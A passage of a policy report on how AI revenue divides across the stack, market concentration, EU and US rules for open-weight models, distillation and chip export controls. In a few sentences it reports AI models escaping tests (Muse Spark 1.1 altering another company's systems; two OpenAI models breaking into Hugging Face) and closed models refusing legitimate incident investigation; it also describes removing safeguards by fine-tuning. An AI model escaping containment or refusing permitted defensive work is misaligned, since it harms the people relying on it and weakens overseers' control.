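With this correction, the top three layers keep about $73 of each $100 instead of $92. That would still be most of the money, but $64 of it comes from the two 40% margins that Tunguz assumed or modelled for applications and inference. If competition halved the inference provider's margin to 20% while the application kept its 40%, the customer's bill would fall by a quarter, and the cloud would receive $48 of every $100 instead of $36. If models and the services that run them are becoming commodities, a growing share of customers' spending should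 go to compute.

Compute prices are rising too. The $9 per watt is an average across CoreWeave's existing contracts. Its chief executive said in November that new four- and five-year contracts were moving towards $20 to $25, and that some capacity was selling for more than $40. If the cloud provider charged $20 and the customer still paid $25, the application and the inference provider would have $5 to share instead of $16.

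The $100 also leaves out a difference in timing. A cloud company pays for its chips upfront and earns the money back over several years. Nvidia's operating profit in one quarter was nearly five times Anthropic's revenue for half a year, so the industry is buying chips well ahead of what customers spend on AI. This is why most of today's profit goes to chip and memory makers. Tunguz's chain is closer to how the money might divide later, if enough customers turn up. If they don't, the cloud companies and their lenders will take the first losses, because Nvidia has already been paid for the chips it delivered.

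### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices give some idea of who investors expect to gain or lose from cheap models. Taboga compared share prices in the days around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of US shares | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
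| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

The US market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered most. DeepSeek said that R1 was cheap to train as well as to use, and Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol to run on a standard set of tests, and it was about half as fast. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as one more supplier of an existing product, which was bad news for other companies selling similar models. One of those companies, Zhipu, had offered the best open-weight model until K3 arrived.

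Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but their share prices barely moved. This fits Teece's argument, because both companies own other businesses that benefit from better models.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Companies were announcing earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares generally and reacting to renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these effects and does not claim that the releases caused the falls. Zhipu and MiniMax also had no publicly traded shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have lowered their share prices just as much. Alphabet fits the theory poorly, because it fell further than Nvidia in July despite owning a huge cloud business and some of the world's most widely used products.

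Investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025, but the company's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and has since reached $115.8 billion. Cheaper answers led people to ask for many more of them, and newer models use more computation for each task.

### How concentrated is each layer?

A company can keep earning a rent only if competitors cannot easily enter its market, so it helps to know how many suppliers each layer has. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. If one company has 90% of a market and many tiny ones share the rest, the index is about 90², or 8,100. A monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

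Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. The table includes this number because it is easier to picture than the index.

| Market | Shares counted by | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | Company | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Company | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
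| Advanced packaging | Company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | Company | About 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production | Country | 9,804 | 1 |

Lithography machines print the circuits, and advanced packaging joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Most debate about competition in AI concerns the downstream end of the stack, where Akimitsu finds the least concentration.

The first five rows of the series count companies, but the last counts countries. When Akimitsu counts leading models by their developers' countries, the index is 5,539, higher than the figure for memory, because nearly all of the developers are American or Chinese. By individual developer, it is only about 490. The 5,539 figure is provisional because it covers just 23 models released up to July 2026. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese developers released 48% of the models and American developers 41%,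 which gives an index of roughly 4,000.

The choice between counting countries and counting companies affects other rows as well. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Akimitsu's figures imply that Samsung and the American company Micron each have a little over a fifth of the market, so counting by country would raise the index for memory from 4,174 to about 6,600. The index for gallium would fall if Akimitsu counted each Chinese producer separately. Counting by country is better for judging whether a government could cut off supply, because one export ban can bind every producer in the country, while counting by company is better for judging who can raise prices.

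The low score for models also depends on Akimitsu's use of data from OpenRouter, whose customers are unusually price-sensitive. According to the World Economic Forum article, three providers have an 88% share among US enterprises. Even if they split that share equally, the index would be about 2,600, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The score for packaging may be too high because it covers a type of packaging named after TSMC's CoWoS process, and a market defined that narrowly was always likely to belong mostly to TSMC.

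Concentration does not predict profit very well either. SK hynix has two competitors and a higher operating margin than TSMC, which has almost no competitors in packaging. Gallium is a clearer case. At $1,000 a kilogram, the world's 2025 production of about 909 tonnes would sell for $0.9 billion, less than Nvidia's average daily revenue.

### Why a large profit is not the same as leverage

A government can make an input more expensive, for example by taxing it, or it can deny people the input altogether. Akimitsu uses a standard formula from economics to show why these two measures work on different layers. Let p be the price of an input, x the amount needed for one unit of the product, and C the total cost of that unit. The input's share of the cost, written θ, is:

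θ = p × x ÷ C

If an input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by θ%, where θ is the input's share of that cost. A tax on the input therefore raises the product's cost substantially only if the input makes up a large share of it.

CoreWeave's accounts show how much a tax on equipment could raise a company's costs. In the third quarter, its operating costs were $3.45 billion, of which $1.89 billion was depreciation and amortisation, so θ was about 0.55. Suppose a government put a 20% tax on such equipment, sellers passed it on in full, and CoreWeave had bought everything it owned at the higher price. Its operating costs would rise by 0.55 × 20%, or 11%, which is $378 million a quarter and well above its operating profit of $207 million. CoreWeave would have to charge about 10% more or buy less equipment. In practice, its costs would rise gradually over several years, because the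 tax would apply only to new purchases.

A 20% tax on electricity would have much less effect. Electricity accounts for about $3.20 of each $100 in Tunguz's chain, so the tax would add 64 cents to the customer's bill.

Large rents can also weaken a tax's effect. Nvidia could lower its prices enough to cancel out the 20% tax and still have a gross margin of about 70%. If it did, the government would collect the money, but chips would cost cloud companies the same as before, and people would go on using AI much as they do now. A tax on Nvidia's profits would probably work similarly. It might be a good source of revenue, but it would give the government little influence over how anyone uses the chips.

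Denying a manufacturer an input can do far more harm than raising its price. Gallium, which is used in components such as lasers and power electronics, is a clear example. Suppose a server costs $300,000 and contains $3 worth of gallium, so that θ is 0.00001. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the server would cost $27 more, an increase of less than a hundredth of 1%. But if the manufacturer could not get any gallium and had no substitute, it could not build the server and would lose the $300,000 sale.

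China used its position as the only large supplier of gallium when it began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the US in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, but the ban did not stop the production of AI hardware, since Nvidia's revenue has doubled in the past year. Being the only large supplier gives a country leverage only when buyers have run out of stocks, indirect imports and alternatives.

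Low profits can help preserve this kind of leverage. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and while the metal stayed cheap nobody had much reason to restart. High profits, by contrast, attract competitors. Buyers who lose their supply also look for other sources, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc operations could yield five times the world's current gallium output. They would need extra equipment to recover the metal, but no new mines.

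The natural targets for export controls are layers with high profits and few substitutes, such as TSMC's chip-making. Applications may keep $40 of every $100 that customers spend, but they are easier to replace. If a government shut down one bookkeeping program, its users would switch to another.

A government can regulate a company's conduct even if the company is unprofitable and what it sells isn't scarce. For example, CoreWeave makes a net loss and has plenty of competitors, but a government can still require it to find out who is renting its machines. Profit matters mainly because such checks cost money, which could be a problem for inference providers if competition keeps cutting their margins.

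## What can still be controlled at the weights themselves?

Governments have most control over a model's weights before the developer publishes them. Until then, a law can require the developer to test the model, and the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. Once the weights are public, a government can act only on the companies that distribute them or build on them, such as download sites and contractors that sell software based on the model. A developer that keeps its weights secret avoids this problem, but competitors can still copy some of the model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions.

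### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which Gomes describes, normally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its developer has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must also look for and reduce serious dangers, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

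Developers that publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation requirements and from having to inform other companies. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

Kimi K3 is probably one of them. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. K3 uses 104 billion:

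6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25 operations

K3 would therefore exceed the EU threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported using nearly 15 trillion for its much smaller V3 model in 2024.

The rules are weaker for people who modify a model after release. Under the guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Retraining a model of K3's size on half a million tokens would take about 3 × 10^17, a ten-millionth of that. Doing damage probably takes even less. Gomes reports that a few dozen training examples can be enough to strip out a model's safeguards, and those would normally total far fewer than half a million tokens. A person who makes a model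 dangerous this way usually has no duties under these rules, even though the original developer does. Other laws may apply to what that person does with the model.

The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can deter even a company with almost no revenue if the EU can collect from it. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. That would end the official download but would not affect the copies people already have.

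### Who does a $500 million threshold cover?

Three US states have passed similar laws for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

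New York applies these duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California uses the same figure. The threshold spares small companies and works well for closed models. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, for example, was more than 30 times the threshold.

Revenue is a worse guide to a developer's importance when its models are cheap or free. A company charging $20 per million tokens reaches the $500 million threshold after selling 25 trillion tokens, while one charging $1 has to sell 500 trillion. If customers download the weights and run the model themselves, or pay an inference provider to run it, the developer may earn nothing. A model could become one of the most widely used in New York without its developer crossing the threshold.

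Large companies such as Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent exceed $500 million in revenue from their other businesses alone. The threshold is most likely to miss companies that do little besides develop models. One company it might miss is Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) gives Beam's size as 501 billion parameters.

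California's law also applies only to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. By the same rule of thumb, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that level. That seems unlikely, though other kinds of training could add to the total. K3, the largest open model announced by July 2026, may therefore be subject to the EU's strictest rules but exempt from California's, regardless of Moonshot's revenue.

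A state would also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no offices or customers there. Legislators could replace the revenue threshold with one based on a model's capability or how many people download it. Either would fit open-weight models better, but download counts miss copies that people pass on, and a new threshold would not solve the problem of jurisdiction.

### Could the US government stop a release?

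The US government reviews some new models for safety before release. The programme is voluntary and largely secret, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers the exclusion a mistake and uses Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an error by the testing company and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks this should not excuse the new model from the tests that the old one needed.

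Testing an open model is useful despite the common objection that anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards, because tests can measure what a model is able to do as well as what it refuses to do. Testing it with the safeguards removed shows what the public will have once somebody else removes them. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, by pointing out that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. This is true, but it is a weaker answer because the developer of a closed model can spot the abuse and cut off the customer.

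Tests mean little if a developer can fail them and publish anyway, so a stricter system would require a licence to publish. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds precedents in how US agencies approve aircraft designs, medicines and nuclear plants. The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment, which makes courts suspicious of any rule requiring permission to publish. The paper concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Even a lawful licensing system could bind only developers within reach of US law, and most of the capable open models come from China.

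### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they release it. When Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement.

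Hacking is probably hard to remove because it relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs will be fairly good at exploiting them, even if it has never read about an attack.

The more common safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, does not last. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that people can undo such training in minutes. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, for help in starting a pandemic, and the model answered.

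Removing the material before training seems to last longer, because anyone who wants the knowledge back has to teach it to the model again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data for small models. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as other safeguards had survived. But they could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it with the question.

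Even 300 million tokens is not much for a well-funded group. Retraining a model of K3's size on that many tokens would take less than a ten-thousandth of the compute at which the EU starts to treat someone who modifies a model as its developer. Filtering can therefore keep a dangerous skill from amateurs for some time, but probably not from a government or a large criminal organisation. Filtering also depends on the developer's goodwill, unless a law such as the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks requires it.

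### The rise and fall of an export control on weights

The US government has tried once to control the export of weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export classification for them, ECCN 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies would need a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau expected to refuse most applications, but it exempted companies based in the US and 18 partner countries for most destinations, as long as they met security conditions. The rule also covered some foreign developers that had used chips made with US technology.

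The bureau was trying to prevent theft. It reasoned that if a terrorist group obtained an advanced model's weights even once, the group could keep the model's abilities permanently, and further copying would be hard to stop. It placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used the same models over the internet, because they never received the weights.

Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies used these models to build products such as translation software, and independent researchers used them to study safety.

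This exemption would have weakened the control on closed models too. The bureau also exempted any closed model that was less capable than an open-weight one, because anybody could already download something better. Each new open-weight release could therefore have ended the licence requirement for a group of older closed models. At the end of 2026, open models were three or four months behind on general tests, so a typical closed model might have needed a licence for only that long. A developer could also have escaped the requirement by publishing its model's weights, which would have given them to the people the rule was meant to keep them from.

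Companies never had to comply with the requirements, which were due to start on 15 May 2025, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and that the Commerce Department should have submitted the non-enforcement decision to Congress. The bureau finally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026, noting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it "has never been enforced". The new rule mostly concerns chips, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it also deletes ECCN 4E091.

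The US government had meanwhile found another way to restrict closed models. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic used a general power to tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. The order went further than the 2025 rule by restricting people's use of the models even though the weights stayed with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. If a court ruled that it does not, the government would lose its quickest way to control closed models.

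### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

Kimi K3 led some US officials to look for a way to restrict open-weight models after all. Four days after Moonshot announced the model, Axios reported on measures the administration had considered. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists among them limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure that might discourage companies from using Chinese models without an outright ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

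On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. According to Truth on the Market, he also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions or placement on the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account.

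Much of the technology industry opposed restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July published by Microsoft and signed by more than 200 organisations, argued that open models increase competition and help defenders find security flaws. It conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and even OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or inference, so they gain when models are free.

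Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example of open models helping defenders. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the download site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The staff then used a version of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help work out what had happened.

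Existing law would also make a ban difficult. An Entity List designation limits what Americans can send to a company, as Truth on the Market explains, but it does not stop them from downloading the company's published model. The president has wider emergency powers over foreign trade, but the law that grants them exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could write a new law for models, but that law would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

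By mid-October, the government had neither banned Chinese models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. The major export rule that followed in November restricted Chinese companies' access to chips but left Americans free to download Chinese models.

Congress has concentrated on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, covering models from ten companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Congress was still negotiating over the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

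Purchasing rules avoid the legal problems of a ban, because a government can generally choose what it buys. They could also influence companies outside the government, since a software maker with federal customers may not want to maintain a separate version for everyone else. But buyers may not know which model a product contains. The Senate draft also covers "derivative models", made by retraining, compressing, merging or distilling a banned one. The version of GLM-5.2 that helped Hugging Face would probably count, because Nvidia made it by compressing a model from Z.ai, one of the ten companies. Its origin was obvious from its name, but a company that retrained a Chinese model and renamed it could hide the origin much more easily.

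### What could a ban on downloads achieve?

MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models in general, but he thinks the government should be able to ban a particular model that fails a safety test. He argues that such a ban could be enforced because most people get open weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies. A ban would not remove every copy, but he notes that governments also enforce laws against guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break them.

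The usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the journalist Tony Peng, is that copies spread around the world within minutes. Criminals abroad would keep the model after law-abiding American companies gave it up. Some download sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope in China, are also beyond the reach of US law.

How much a ban on a model's weights can achieve depends on the model's size. If the US banned Kimi K3, a determined user could still find the 1.56-terabyte file, but running it at a useful speed takes about 16 data-centre chips. Without a cloud provider willing to host it, that user would have to buy the hardware or find a provider in another country, so the ban would make K3 considerably harder to use, at least in the US. A ban would have less effect on a model that fits on a gaming card, because people could simply download it or pass it to each other on a portable drive.

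A ban would also be hard to define. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and many were modified versions of others. Hugging Face could easily remove the official copy of a banned model. To find modified versions, it would have to compare weights or rely on what uploaders told it, and people who wanted to evade the ban would lie.

The comparison with guns also has limits, because seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, while deleting a file from one website does nothing to the other copies. A ban would work better against widespread, casual misuse, which grows with the number of people who have easy access, than against a rare catastrophe that needs only one capable group. It would also take the model away from defenders like the investigators at Hugging Face.

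MacCarthy accepts that the US cannot solve the problem of foreign copies alone and suggests working with China, whose government could stop its developers from publishing a dangerous model. The two governments already cooperate against online scams and child abuse networks, and planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. He argues that the US would have more bargaining power if it required every model to pass US safety tests before entering the American market.

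### How distillation gets around secret weights

A company can keep its weights secret and still lose much of what makes them valuable. A competitor can use distillation to train its own model on the original model's outputs, without having the original weights. If it then publishes the new model, abilities that the first company had kept behind a paid service become free to download, without the original safeguards.

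Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Truth on the Market. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. A company would have to look for patterns across thousands of accounts to detect the copying.

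Export controls on weights do not address distillation, which requires only access to a model over the internet. ECCN 4E091 would have left foreigners free to use closed models that way. Truth on the Market argues that the company selling access should be responsible, because only it can see how users sign up, how they pay and what they ask. Restricting open models instead would protect companies from the consequences of their own poor security. Microsoft's letter adds that distillation is also a normal research technique, which developers often use on their own models, and that the law should deal only with unlawful copying.

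Anthropic introduced stronger defences against copying in October 2026. Zhou reports that it made its models' reasoning harder to extract, limited or banned suspicious accounts and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic said these measures had cut the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. They also cost it revenue and sometimes inconvenienced legitimate customers. Anthropic urged other developers and cloud companies to follow, since copiers will otherwise move to whichever service is least protected.

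These defences may already be slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better protection against distillation and said that new US restrictions on computing power could delay the model until 2027. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

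One delayed model is weak evidence, and Z.ai may have had other problems its staff did not mention. But if the defences hold, open-weight models will take longer to match the best closed ones, and laws that apply only to the large closed developers will cover the newest abilities for longer.

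## What do chips still let governments do?

A government that restricts AI chips can slow the training of the next open-weight model and limit how many copies of existing models run at once. It cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or see what a chip computes after the sale. The US has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese laboratories have kept publishing strong models, partly by using smuggled and rented chips. But they sometimes pay several times the American price for chips, and they would probably release models sooner without the controls.

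### Who has jurisdiction over a chip?

Several countries share the work of making an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Nvidia designs its accelerators in California. TSMC prints the circuits in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines, and packages the processors with high-bandwidth memory, most of it South Korean. Other companies build the accelerators into servers and sell them around the world.

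| Step | Main suppliers | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (US for Micron) |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | US |

Each government can require licences for exports from its own territory. The Dutch government, for instance, has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. A chip that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre need not pass through the US, but the US claims jurisdiction over many such chips through its foreign direct product rule.

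Under the US foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can fall under US export law if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or if the factory's major equipment derives from American technology. The US then requires a licence if it restricts that kind of product for that destination or buyer. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to make it. Neither company is American, but TSMC needs a US licence because its factories depend on American machines. If it went ahead without one, the Commerce Department could fine it or cut off its supply of American equipment.

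In 2020, the US used its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It extended the rule to advanced AI chips for China in 2022 and to high-bandwidth memory in 2024. The rule gives the US leverage only while foreign factories need American equipment. The US also needs its allies' help. It exempts chip-making machines exported from the Netherlands and Japan because both governments run their own controls.

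US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. In December 2025, the US government agreed to allow H200 sales to China, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland since.

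### What a shortage of chips can prevent

A rough calculation shows how many chips a developer needs to train a large open model. Suppose the training takes 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk and possibly close to what Kimi K3 took. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds

That is about 290,000 days on one chip, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and paying customers, so a laboratory with only 10,000 would progress slowly. Still, a government would have to keep China's total supply very low to stop such a run altogether.

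Chips also limit how widely people can use a model after its release. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs 16 H200s, so the 40,000 licensed H200s could run at most 2,500 copies. Each copy can answer many people at once, but a company with millions of users, or a state running huge numbers of AI agents, would soon run short of chips. A criminal group that wanted only one copy would need just 16 chips.

### How many chips reach China anyway?

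Researchers compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of these. The range is wide because the rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

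Epoch put the documented number of smuggled chips at roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's AI compute. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half.

Trade records offer a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records rarely match exactly, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, try to separate restricted servers from ordinary ones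 by price in *No Red Flags*. They calculate that servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

SemiAnalysis thinks restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 in a large cluster accounts for about 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million H100s. This is well above Epoch's median but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher.

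Even the manufacturer can struggle to find its chips. Grunewald describes how Nvidia, at the US government's request, audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but the auditors found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Chips in warehouses draw no power, so they lack the large power supply that makes a big cluster easy to detect.

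China's own production is harder to estimate. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Each was less powerful than Nvidia's best. If he was right, China's factories supplied much less computing power in 2025 than smugglers had delivered in total by the end of that year, at least by Epoch's median estimate. Output has probably grown since, and forecasts of future growth differ enormously.

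### Moonshot's search for chips

Moonshot is an example of how a laboratory under these controls gets its hardware. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused it of distillation and wrote that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms. Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that Moonshot had also got around Chinese controls on importing the chips.

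Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, but this does not settle whether Moonshot had the chips. A week later, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was looking for more of the chips to train a significantly larger model.

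More detailed evidence came in November, when Bloomberg found financing documents for a deal that Moonshot had apparently signed in August. Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) describes 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. They belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcohol. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers and received no support from it. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked about the records, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in them.

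If the documents are accurate, Moonshot rented the servers for about $2 million each, which Bloomberg estimated was four and a half times the going rate in the US. For this deal, the ban worked like a heavy tax on computing, with the proceeds going to smugglers and middlemen.

The deal was also small, covering 256 B300s at the usual eight chips per server. Each B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so all 256 would take about 15 months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. They would be more useful for serving customers than for training, since each server has enough memory for one copy of K3. If Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips, it must have had many more of them elsewhere.

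Moonshot relies heavily on chips outside China. After the US restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips in November, the company scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that losing all overseas access could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or longer.

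Such a delay would put open models further behind closed ones. If each major release started about three months behind, as K3 did, and nobody published a better open model in between, the lag would grow to nine months before the next release on a six-month cycle and to 15 months on a yearly one. In practice, smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro and models from other developers would close some of that gap. The forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes that enforcement succeeds completely, which it never has.

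### Could a chip report its own location?

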